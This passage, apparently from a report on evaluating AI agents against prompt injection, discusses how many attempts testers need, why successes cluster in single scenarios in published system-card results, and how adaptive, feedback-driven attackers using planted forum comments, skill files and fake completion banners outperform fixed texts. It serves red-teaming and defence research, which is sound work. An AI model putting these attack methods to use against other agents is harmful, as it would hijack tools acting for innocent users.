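A tester can avoid Fiu's memory problem by starting each attempt with a fresh copy of the agent. But the attempts may still use the same planted text, which can matter just as much.

Suppose nine wordings out of ten never work, while the tenth works half the time. The average success rate across all wordings is then 5%. A tester who picks 50 wordings at random and tries each once has a 92% chance of seeing a success, but one who picks a single wording at random and tries it 50 times has only a 10% chance, because most wordings never work. Either tester might report "0 of 50" and calculate an upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate, but the second tester's bound applies only to the wording tried.

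It is uncertain how much this matters for real models. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The model summarised text that contained a planted instruction, with two samples taken for each prompt. The paper reports a dispersion ratio of 1.24 and describes it as close to independent. This kind of ratio compares the variation in the results with the variation that independent attempts would produce, so 1 means independence and a higher value means that successes bunch together.

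The most effective style of attack worked about half the time. At the measured rates, an attacker using it would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the attacker resent the same prompt each time, the chance would be 93.6%.

An attacker would hardly notice the difference, but it matters to a tester because the chance that all ten attempts fail rises 16-fold, from 0.4% to 6.4%. Ten failures are therefore much weaker evidence that the attack doesn't work.

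These figures are rough because each success rate rests on 24 samples, and the researchers reconstructed the counts from printed percentages because they hadn't kept the raw log. The uncertainty ranges for 99.6% and 93.6% overlap slightly. A common correction divides the number of attempts by the dispersion ratio, which would turn 50 attempts into about 40 and raise the upper bound from 5.8% to about 7%. But a ratio based on two samples per prompt may be far too low for a test that sends the same prompt 50 times.

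*Decision Hijacking* (2026) describes a system, Jev, for which repeating an attack adds almost nothing. Jev assigns probabilities to a set of possible actions. The researchers sent it 510 different attack cases, five times each, and ran the full set three times. In 506 of the cases, the attacker's chosen action came up equally often in all three rounds. If many of the attacks had worked about half the time, the counts would have differed far more. Most must have worked nearly always or nearly never, so after one failure against Jev, four more with the same text add little information. A computer-use agent takes many more steps, and any of them can go differently on another attempt, so repeating a text should usually reveal more than it did here.

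A January 2025 experiment by CAISI shows the effect of repeated attempts when the chance of success differs between cases. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking but is now long out of date, so the rates don't describe current models. The agent worked with simulated tools for tasks such as email and banking. CAISI tried five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious script. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

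CAISI wanted to show this increase because most tests at the time tried each attack only once. But 80% is much lower than the simple formula predicts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, five attempts would have reached 98%, and 25 would have made success practically certain. Some attacks must have worked almost at once while others kept failing, which the 57% average doesn't show. Even 25 failures would not show that the agent was immune to a particular attack, because the upper bound on the attack's success rate would still be 11%.

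## Why results from one task or setting do not carry over to another

An average like CAISI's 57% could come from an agent that is moderately weak everywhere, or from one that is very weak in some scenarios and sound in the rest. The difference affects how a tester should spend a few hours, and whether they can infer anything about scenarios they didn't try. Anthropic's system cards, the test results it publishes with new models, help distinguish the two cases because they give both the attempt success rate and the scenario success rate.

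### Fifteen successes in one scenario

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a test on 14 computer-use scenarios. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that revises its planted text according to how models respond. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. With no safeguards and with "thinking" on, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all of them in the same scenario.

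Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total, so its 0.54% success rate means about 15 successes. All of them were in one scenario, which had a success rate of 7.5%. Shade's other 2,600 attempts, across the remaining 13 scenarios, all failed.

If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, each would have had a 66% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, so attacks would have succeeded in about nine of them. The overall rate of 0.54% therefore doesn't describe any scenario well. It is 14 times too low for the weak scenario and too high for the others, whose average rate has an upper bound of about 0.12%.

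The same card includes a test of Opus 5 as a programming agent on 40 coding scenarios. In that test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, almost exactly the computer-use rate, but the successes were spread over 13 scenarios. The two results call for different repairs, which the attempt rates alone don't show. Fixing the one weak computer-use scenario would have removed every success that Shade found on the desktop, but a single fix of that kind in the coding test would have left 12 weak scenarios.

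### How to spend 56 attempts

Suppose a tester faces the same 14 scenarios and doesn't know which one is weak. The tester has 56 attempts, slightly more than a single copy of the agent could make in the four-hour budget described earlier. If each attempt at the weak scenario has a 7.5% chance of success, the outcome depends heavily on how the tester divides the attempts among the scenarios.

| Plan | Chance of including the weak scenario | Chance of a success there | Overall chance |
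|---|---|---|---|
| 4 attempts at each of the 14 scenarios | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| 14 attempts at each of 4 random scenarios | 29% | 66% | 19% |
| 56 attempts at 1 random scenario | 7% | 99% | 7% |

Spreading the attempts across scenarios works better because a repeat helps only if the earlier attempts at that scenario failed. The first attempt at the weak scenario adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of finding the weakness there, the second adds 6.9, and the fourteenth adds only 2.7. If the tester has no reason to prefer either scenario, an attempt at an untried one is always worth at least as much as another attempt at one already tried.

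Even the best of these plans misses the weakness 73% of the time. The tester would then report 0 successes in 56 attempts and an upper bound of 5.2% on the average success rate, which is below the weak scenario's rate of 7.5%. Eight copies of the agent would allow 400 attempts, or 28 at each scenario, and raise the chance of finding the weakness to 89%.

Testers often have a reason to prefer some scenarios. Putting all 56 attempts into one scenario works better than spreading them across scenarios if the tester has more than a 27% chance of picking the weak one, about four times the chance of a random guess. An experienced tester who has seen the agent's permissions might choose that well.

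Set-up time also favours fewer scenarios. Suppose the tester has 150 minutes, each new scenario takes ten minutes to prepare, and each attempt takes three. Preparing all 14 scenarios would leave time for only three attempts, and the chance of finding the weakness would fall to 1.6%. The tester would do best with four or five scenarios, which give a chance of about 14%. It is therefore worth having the client prepare the scenarios before the testing session starts.

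These figures are probably overestimates of the tester's chances, because the 7.5% is an average over 200 attempts by an attacker that Gray Swan had optimised on these same scenarios. A person writing four comments from scratch may well do worse.

### Variation within and between scenarios

The outcome changes from one attempt to the next within a scenario, and the underlying success rate differs between scenarios. Repeating a scenario reduces the uncertainty about its own success rate, but only testing more scenarios reduces the uncertainty that comes from differences between them.

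Opus 5's results show how large the second kind can be. If all 2,800 attempts were independent, the 0.54% success rate would have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.14 percentage points. But if the 14 scenarios are a sample from all the scenarios someone might care about, the standard error should be calculated from the 14 success rates, one of 7.5% and 13 of zero. It is then 0.54 points, as large as the estimate. For estimating the average across all those scenarios, the 2,800 attempts give only about as much precision as 190 independent ones would.

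The share of scenarios that Shade can break is even less certain. With one broken scenario out of 14, the 95% upper bound on that share, *q*, solves

(1 − *q*)^14 + 14*q*(1 − *q*)^13 = 0.05

which gives about 30%. A further thousand attempts at each of the 14 scenarios would hardly help, because the bound depends on how many scenarios there are. It also assumes that somebody drew them at random.

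A standard way to put both kinds of variation into one calculation is the beta-binomial model. It gives each scenario its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Attempts within a scenario are then independent at that scenario's rate. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the chance that a randomly chosen scenario survives *k* attempts is

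*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)

Each factor in this product is closer to 1 than the one before it, because each failure makes it more likely that the scenario is resistant and therefore less likely that the next attempt will succeed.

One weak scenario is not enough to fit such a curve for Opus 5, but there is more data for an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that with thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt by Shade in a computer-use scenario succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, Shade had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the scenarios. That percentage fits 11 of 14 scenarios, and the later cards also used 14.

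If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all of them, but three apparently remained unbroken. Setting *a* to about 0.29 and *b* to about 1.35 reproduces both published figures, and the model then gives estimates for the values between them.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken if all have the same rate | Scenarios broken in the beta-binomial model |
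|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 40% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% |
| 25 | 99% | 61% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 79% |

In this model, the first attempt at a new scenario has a 17.8% chance of success, but an eleventh attempt after ten failures in the same scenario has only a 2.5% chance. A tester who has learnt a good deal about one scenario from ten failures therefore still knows very little about the next.

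Under the model, repeating a scenario gives less information about the average rate than trying a new one, because attempts at the same scenario are correlated. The correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), here about 0.38. When a tester makes *k* attempts at each scenario, dividing the total number of attempts by 1 + 0.38(*k* − 1) gives roughly the equivalent number of attempts at different scenarios. Fifty attempts, split into five at each of ten scenarios, give about as much information as 20 attempts at 20 different scenarios.

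Two published figures are just enough to set the curve's two parameters, so they can't show whether its shape is right. Shade can also refine its texts, so its later attempts may be stronger than its early ones, contrary to the assumption of a constant rate within each scenario. The middle rows are best read as a plausible illustration of how quickly repeated attempts stop helping.

### Other models and settings

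Opus 5 isn't the only model to show this concentration. Anthropic published further computer-use results in September with Claude Fable 5.1, and the three cards give the figures below. All come from tests run without safeguards designed against planted instructions. The last column shows how many scenarios would have broken if each model had been equally vulnerable in all 14.

| Model and date of card | Thinking | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, of 14 | Expected at equal rates |
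|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | On | 17.8% | 11 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8, July | On | 7.14% | 7 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5, July | On | 2.25% | 4 | 14 |
| Mythos 5, July | On | 0.82% | 4 | 11 |
| Opus 5, July | On | 0.54% | 1 | 9 |
| Opus 5, September | On | 0.18% | 1 | 4 |
| Opus 5, September | Off | 3.57% | 4 | 14 |
| Fable 5, September | On | 2.50% | 6 | 14 |
| Fable 5.1, September | On | 0.07% | 2 | 2 |

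Every row except Fable 5.1 has fewer broken scenarios than an even spread of successes would produce. Fable 5.1 matches the equal-rate column, but it had only two successes in 2,800 attempts, too few to show a pattern.

Opus 5 appears three times, with quite different results. With thinking on, successful attacks against it fell from about 15 in July to five in September. At the September rate, the tester with four attempts per scenario would have found the weakness about 10% of the time instead of 27%. The September test differed from the July one because classifiers meant to detect requests about hacking or biology could pass a request to an older model, which then answered instead of Opus 5.

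Turning thinking off had a much larger effect. In July, Anthropic reported 0.39% and one broken scenario for Opus 5 without thinking, but Gray Swan later found that a changed default had left thinking on in those runs. The corrected September figures are 3.57% and four scenarios, or about 100 successes instead of five. A firm that turns thinking off to make its agent faster or cheaper can't rely on a test run with thinking on.

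The firm also cannot assume that extended thinking always helps a model resist attacks. In the February tests, Shade succeeded in 41.8% of single attempts against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and 19.0% without it. In July, a larger share of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded with thinking than without it (7.14% compared with 6.21%), but they succeeded in fewer scenarios (seven compared with nine).

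Anthropic has since released newer models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic says the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Better average results wouldn't rule out a new weakness in a scenario where Opus 5 had none. In September, fewer than half as many attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but they succeeded in two scenarios instead of one.

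### Coding agents and desktop agents

The widest gap in the February card is between Opus 4.6 working on a graphical desktop and the same model working as a coding agent. Shade broke 78.6% of the desktop scenarios in 200 attempts. It broke none of the coding scenarios, even with the same thinking setting and no safeguards. A firm that tested only the coding agent would not have learned that the desktop agent was highly vulnerable.

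Models resisted planted instructions better in code than on a screen, but much of that gap may come from the stronger attacker used in the desktop tests. An earlier version of Shade had stopped succeeding against Claude Opus 4.5 on the desktop when thinking was on, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger one. The earlier version also had a 0% success rate on the desktop against Opus 4.6 with thinking, even after 200 attempts.

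Later results support this reading. Coding had looked like the safer setting in February, but by September Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker for coding as well. That attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on and broke all 40 coding scenarios, while the desktop attacker succeeded in 0.18% of attempts and broke one scenario.

A benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers allows a somewhat fairer comparison. Participants in public competitions wrote attacks on AI models, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked against several of them. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts has a 4.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 when the agent uses a graphical desktop, 0.3% when it writes code, and 0.0% when it calls other programs directly without a screen. The overall figure is 1.0%, so a buyer who relied on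 it would underestimate the risk of a desktop agent by a factor of about four.

Some of the results reported for "Fable 5.1" come from the older Opus 4.8, and the share varies by setting. On this benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over in roughly half of the coding attempts but fewer than 10% of the desktop ones, because planted instructions in coding tasks more often set off the hacking classifier. In Shade's original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts there, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

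The results on those 369 requests are encouraging, but the requests aren't a fair sample because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. Nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled the removed requests. A customer who tested the desktop agent would mostly have been testing Fable 5.1, while one who tested the coding agent would mostly have been testing Opus 4.8.

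Model rankings don't carry over between settings either. On the desktop, Shade's success rate was 0.82% against Mythos 5 and 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's July browser test, the order was reversed, with rates of 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

### From a vendor's scenarios to a customer's

Anthropic cautions that its desktop test is harsher than real use. The planted text is always somewhere the agent will find it, the scenarios are simplified, and the attacker has practised on Claude. In the July card, Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. It expects attacks to succeed less often in practice.

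That seems reasonable for the average customer, but a particular customer's risk depends on the work its agent does. If attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in one scenario out of 14, a firm whose agent does that kind of work faces a rate of 7.5%, or perhaps half that after a discount for realism, rather than the average of 0.54%. Anthropic's results don't show what made the weak scenario different, so the firm can't tell whether its own work resembles it.

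Changing the scenarios can also change a vendor's headline figure, even when the model stays the same. In July, the competition-based benchmark had 28 scenarios, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. By September, it had 37 scenarios and several hundred more attacks, and the figure for the same model was 4.8%. The September test also allowed older models to take over some requests. Anthropic found that this made little difference to the two Fable models' success rates on the benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks are the likelier explanation for the increase.

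The wording of attacks does carry over to some extent. Some of the texts Gray Swan selected work against several models, so a tester with little time can sensibly start with texts that worked elsewhere. But because Gray Swan kept the texts for working against several models, the benchmark doesn't show how often an attack on one model works on another.

How much a customer's own test can show about scenarios it didn't try depends on which feature of a scenario the weakness is tied to. Suppose that, across the 240 scenarios from the four-hour budget, the agent obeys instructions planted in one of the six possible places 7.5% of the time, whatever the task, goal or configuration. Fifty attempts spread evenly would include about eight at that place and have a 46% chance of at least one successful attack there. With 400 attempts, the chance would be over 99%.

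If the weakness needs one exact combination of place, task, goal and configuration, 50 attempts at 50 different scenarios would have a 1.6% chance of finding it. Even 400 attempts, enough to try every scenario once and most of them twice, would have only a 12% chance. Finding no weakness in a few hours of testing is therefore fair evidence against one that affects a whole category of content, but almost no evidence against one confined to a single combination.

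The tester can't know in advance which kind of weakness the agent has. After a success, the tester can find out by changing one part of the scenario at a time, for instance by moving the planted text from a forum comment to an email. At a success rate of 7.5%, though, a few failures after the move would mean little. If the attack worked equally well from the email, the tester would need 39 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. At three minutes per attempt, testing this one alternative location would take almost two hours with one copy of the agent, or 15 minutes with eight.

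## Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and the skill of the tester

Shade achieved a 7.5% success rate in that weak scenario. A less capable attacker might have failed every time, and a better one might have succeeded half the time.

A fixed attack is a planted text that the tester writes in advance and doesn't change. In an adaptive attack, the tester revises the text after seeing how the agent responded to earlier attempts.

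Fixed attacks suit a short assessment because the tester can collect the texts beforehand and use all 400 attempts in the four-hour budget. Adaptive attacks are limited to the budget's 50 rounds. Between rounds, a person or another language model has to read what the agent did and write the next version.

Some researchers also call an attack adaptive when the attacker merely knows which defence the agent uses. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes this from revising a text after feedback, and the two can have different effects. In *RATION* (2026), the researchers tailored a text by hand to one defence but never revised it, and it worked less often than the benchmark's standard text.

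### Hand-written attacks in a browser

Saban wanted to know whether the techniques in earlier papers still work on newer models when a person rewrites them from their published descriptions. The benchmark has eight small websites, 24 multi-step tasks and 56 attack texts, which were written by hand without using a program to optimise the wording.

Only 158 of the 793 runs used the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the headline result of 0 successes in 140 comes from these runs. Another 564 runs were single-step tasks on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in about 6.5% of those, almost always by convincing the agent that it had already finished. These successes at least show that the scoring program can recognise an attack that works. The remaining 71 runs covered longer tasks on the same older models.

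The missing 18 runs all involved a banking task. In two of them, one with each model, the agent stopped early because a banner claimed the task was complete. Saban leaves the task out because the scoring program used an outdated account balance. But that error affected whether the agent got credit for the user's task, not whether it obeyed the banner, so 2 in 158 seems the fairer count. Saban reports both counts, and including the banking task raises the upper end of the two-sided interval from 2.60% to 4.49%.

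Pooling the two models also makes the result look more precise than it is for either one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 82 of the 140 runs and GPT-5.4 for 58, which gives one-sided upper bounds of 3.6% and 5.0%. Four of the 140 were control runs with no attack. In another ten, GPT-5.4 ran out of steps before finishing the user's task.

Saban also varied the agent's standing instructions. None of the 24 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this experiment worked, even when the instructions told the agent to follow notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training. That is plausible, but each version of the instructions had only about six runs, so the upper bound on the attack success rate for any one version is 39%.

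A separate experiment used an automated search that adds random tokens to the end of a hand-written text and keeps whichever ending scores best. The search made five attempts at each combination of two tasks, five texts and two models. All 100 attempts failed, and together they cost about $10.

This search was only nominally adaptive. It scored 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, so as long as every attempt failed, a near miss scored the same as a hopeless text. *RAISED* (2026) describes the same problem with a more sophisticated attacker, whose score stayed at zero against most of the models it attacked, and concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness." Saban likewise says the 100 failures put no limit on what a stronger search could do.

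### The same models as coding agents

The results were very different when Saban planted the attack in a skill file, a set of instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. Developers share these files, so an agent may load one that a stranger wrote. One hand-written attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs, and the best attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100 runs.

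Two other hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 each failed in all 40 of their runs. A tester who tried only one of them would have reported 0 successes in 40 runs and an upper bound of 7.2% on the success rate, even though a third attack hijacks the same agent every time.

Saban thinks AI companies have concentrated their safety training on browsers, where researchers have tested most heavily. Another possible explanation is that an agent is supposed to follow a skill file but only has to read a web page. Saban replies, correctly, that the threat is the same in both cases, with an innocent user and a hostile third party, but the agent still has more reason to trust a skill file than a web page.

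Saban also did 50 browser runs with test pages from another benchmark, VPI-Bench, which the agents viewed as images. The agents started to pursue the attacker's goal in 5 of the 20 runs where the attacker's text was in an email or chat message, and in 1 of the 30 with a pop-up. In most of these cases, a login page stopped the agent before it could send any data.

Saban also notes that the hand-written texts only approximate the originals, that most combinations ran one to three times, and that the study covers just two current models. Saban asks readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that such agents are safe to deploy.

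### Why earlier papers reported much higher rates

Saban also audited six earlier papers on computer-use agents to see whether anyone could still reproduce their main results. Five had released none of their optimised attack texts, and the sixth had released only some. According to Saban, four of the six also relied on models that are no longer available. That count looks too high, because the audit's table lists only one paper whose target models are all gone, and Saban says elsewhere that the two models in Liao and colleagues' study are still accessible. The basic complaint still holds, because testers can't rerun attacks whose texts were never published.

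Saban thinks earlier papers reported success rates of 42% to 98% largely because a program had optimised the wording of the attacks. This fits the 98% result, for which researchers trained a model to write attacks on GPT-4o. But Liao and colleagues wrote their text by hand and still reported 42.9% and 60% on two older Claude models. The audit also includes a figure of 58.3% that counts even agents that only began to follow the attacker. In that study, attackers achieved their goal between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model. Newer models and stricter scoring probably explain a good part of the gap.

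### An attacker that learns from its failures

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agents. They took 50 scenarios from Liao and colleagues' benchmark, in which the agent reads a forum comment while setting up software on a desktop. A language model writes the comment, guided by a list of general principles of persuasion. When an attack fails, the same model reads a summary of what the agent did, diagnoses what went wrong and adds a new principle to the list. Later attacks can use that principle in any scenario.

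The attacker has up to ten attempts at each scenario and stops at the first success. A script then checks the state of the machine. An attack counts only if the agent also completed the user's task, a stricter test than most studies use. The table gives the share of the 50 scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

| Agent's model | Benchmark's fixed text, one attempt | Up to 10 attempts, no feedback | Up to 10 attempts, with feedback |
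|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The attackers in the first and last columns differ in the quality of the texts, the number of attempts and the feedback. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of feedback, since both allow up to ten attempts. Feedback raised the number of broken scenarios from 5 to 12 for Opus 4.8 and from 4 to 14 for Gemini. For these two models, feedback accounts for most of the attackers' improvement over the fixed text.

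The rest could come from better texts or from having ten attempts instead of one. Xiong and colleagues credit the texts, arguing that repeating a fixed text only repeats the same attack. But an agent can respond differently to the same text, so a fair comparison would have given the fixed text ten attempts too.

These rates are rough because there were only 50 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 21% without feedback and from 14% to 37% with it. However, feedback helped the attacker against all three models, and *CoER* (2026) found a similar effect with a limit of three planted texts per case. In that study, removing feedback lowered the attacker's success rate against a small open model from 38.8% to 29.6%.

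The large increases in *BrowseSafe++* are harder to interpret because they lack such a control. The original texts had one attempt, while the revised ones had up to 64. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66%. Repetition alone might explain that whole rise, because 64 independent attempts with a 2.05% chance each would succeed at least once in 73% of tasks. Against GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. Revising the text must have helped there, because 64 attempts at 0.49% would succeed in at most 27% of tasks.

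None of this overturns Saban's result. The two studies have no models in common, and Saban's agents worked in a browser on small test sites, while those in *SIR* controlled a whole desktop with a terminal. The difference between Saban's 0% and the 24% on Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't measure the effect of adaptation.

### Spending 50 attempts

A short assessment can include attackers that learn from failure. In the scenarios that *SIR* eventually broke, the first success took an average of 3.2 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.7 against Gemini. At three minutes per attempt, that is about ten minutes.

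Suppose a tester has 50 attempts and faces scenarios like these. Trying the fixed text once in each of 50 scenarios would give an 87% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.8. Making up to ten adaptive attempts on each of five scenarios would give a 75% chance. Against Gemini, the fixed text failed in all 50 scenarios, while the adaptive plan would have an 81% chance. So a fixed text can be the quicker way to find a weakness, but the tester doesn't know beforehand whether it will work at all.

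The adaptive figures are somewhat higher than this tester should expect, because *SIR* could learn from failures in 50 scenarios and this tester would have only five scenarios. But five scenarios take much less time to set up than 50.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop planted instructions and others to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

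To test planted instructions, the researchers mainly used agents that call simulated tools for tasks such as email and travel. They compared a standard fixed text with an automated search that was allowed up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios. The search wrote new versions using the agent's earlier responses and a score from 1 to 10 for how close each version had come to succeeding. Unlike Saban's search, it therefore had useful feedback even before its first success.

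The fixed text never succeeded against 12 of the 32 combinations of model and defence, counting no defence as an option. From 80 scenarios without a success, a tester would have calculated an upper bound of 3.7% on the success rate. Yet the search succeeded in 47% to 89% of scenarios against the same 12 combinations.

Some of the search's success came from having information about the defence. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request and checks whether the model takes the same suspicious actions. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

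Where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the combination. Saban's limit of five is well below this range. At three minutes per attempt, one copy of the agent would take 39 minutes to run 13 attempts and five and a half hours to run 110, so a tester with one copy might run out of time before breaking the stronger defences. But the search produces eight candidates at a time, so eight copies could run 110 attempts in 14 rounds, which would take 42 minutes plus the time needed to write the texts.

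The models are now old, and these agents did not look at a screen. But *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found the same pattern in computer-use agents more than a year later. The share of attacks that compromised an agent protected by the SnapGuard defence rose from 24.3% to 78.3% once the attacker could adapt.

### Differences between attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison with the automated search, at least one participant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. But a short assessment usually has one tester. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

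The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others and the search ran only once in each. It still suggests that two competent testers could test the same agent for the same number of hours and reach opposite conclusions, much as the ten professionals who tested the university network found mostly different flaws.

Feedback is of limited use to an attacker who lacks the skill to act on it. Xiong and colleagues adapted an earlier system, MUZZLE, which revises a separate text for each scenario. With feedback and ten attempts, it succeeded in 8% of scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 6% on Gemini. Another system, StepJack, spreads the attacker's goal over several linked forum posts. With one attempt and no feedback from the agent under attack, it succeeded in 12% of scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 14% on Gemini.

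An automated attacker may also be much better against some models than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Gray Swan trained Shade's attacks against Claude models, so results for other companies' models aren't directly comparable. A low attack success rate could mean that the model is robust or that the attacker was trained against a different one. Open competitions reduce this problem by bringing in many kinds of attacker. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised You'd Never Know* describes one in which no model was immune.

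### How much help should the attacker get?

Laboratory attackers have advantages that a stranger on a forum may lack. The attacker in *SIR* sees the agent's screens and actions, a summary of its reasoning and whether the attack worked, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge is more than an outsider would normally get. Someone who posts a comment may never learn that an agent read it, and repeated attempts risk detection, as Anthropic mentions. *RAISED* limits its claims to fixed texts because adaptive attackers have an extra capability and testing with them answers a different question.

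Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that people who disagree about whether a defence works are often assuming different attackers.

Testing with a weaker attacker is easiest to justify when outsiders can't access the agent. Suppose a firm builds an agent for its own staff, keeps the configuration private and lets the agent read only a portal where every supplier posts under a verified name. An attacker can't easily practise on this agent, and a few failed attempts could expose them. An adaptive test with full feedback would probably overstate the firm's risk.

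The case is much weaker for a product that anyone can buy. The attacker can subscribe, build a private copy of the forum page, and use it to test and revise the comment as often as they like before posting it once. They still have to guess the user's request and configuration, but many users of a popular product will have similar ones.

Practice on one model or task can also help with another. When Xiong and colleagues took a principle their attacker had learnt from Opus 4.6 and used it on Gemini without further feedback, the share of scenarios broken within ten attempts rose from 8% to 18%. In another experiment, they froze the whole list of learnt principles and gave the attacker one attempt, without feedback, at each of 50 new scenarios based on a user task it had not practised on. The list raised the success rate from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. But the new scenarios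 used the same forum and benchmark, so the benefit might be smaller on an unfamiliar site.

Real attackers sometimes get feedback from the target too. If the goal is to make the agent email a file, attackers know the attack worked when the file arrives. If it doesn't arrive, they learn much less, since the agent may have refused or may never have seen their text.

Short assessments have another reason to give the tester generous access, because seeing screenshots and the agent's reasoning can make up for some of the missing time, as inside information does in Kates's short penetration tests. How much this access distorts the result depends on what the tester claims. It doesn't undermine a claim that a weakness exists, as long as the final attack text stays within the threat model and works again on a fresh copy of the agent.

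The 24% for Opus 4.8 is the share of scenarios that a well-informed attacker broke within ten attempts, not the chance that one comment from a stranger will work. To estimate how often a finished text works, the tester has to rerun it several times unchanged. *SIR* stops at the first success in each scenario, so its results don't show how reliable the successful texts are. *AutoPI* (2026) addresses part of the dispute by reporting the scenario success rate for different numbers of attempts, so readers can choose the figure for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make.

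## Estimating the kinds of attack a test has not found

A tester who finds a text that hijacks the agent can try it in other scenarios and collect successes quickly. If these successes all depend on the same trick, even a long list gives the client little information about other ways to hijack the agent.

*AutoPI* shows that a system can succeed more often while using fewer kinds of attack. Its own system writes attacks from a published list of 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching language. In simulated tasks such as email and banking, the simplest version of this system had 230 successes against the model Qwen3.6-35B, using 26 of the techniques. Three rival systems, designed to succeed as often as possible, had up to 788 successes each but used at most 22 techniques. More than 99% of one rival's successes included a claim of authority.

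This comparison favours AutoPI, because the same list supplied both its attacks and the scoring categories. It also does not adjust for the number of successes, and larger sets of successes tend to include more techniques. When the researchers compared 98 successes from each system, a fuller version of AutoPI still led, but only with about 23 techniques to the best rival's 20.

A search can have a higher success rate and still find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. *AutoPI* cites tests of another system, ASPIRE, in which a search that concentrated on what had already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that kept exploring had a rate of 40.0% and found 81.

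### Retraining on similar attacks

Developers often retrain a model on attacks that have worked against it. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, an article for the news site Help Net Security, Zorz (2026) describes an experiment in which the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence.

The experiment in *PIPETTE* ran two programs that learn to write planted texts, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model called Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice cases and collected 7,132 working texts, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had encountered. Under the most successful method, the copy trained on PISmith's texts obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 test cases, and the other copy in 11.

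The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection did worse in three of the four settings, but after the first setting the gaps were only one or two cases out of 40. Even a gap of 19 to 11 or wider would occur by chance about one time in ten if both copies were equally vulnerable. The experiment therefore shows that a larger collection doesn't reliably improve the defence, but it's weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

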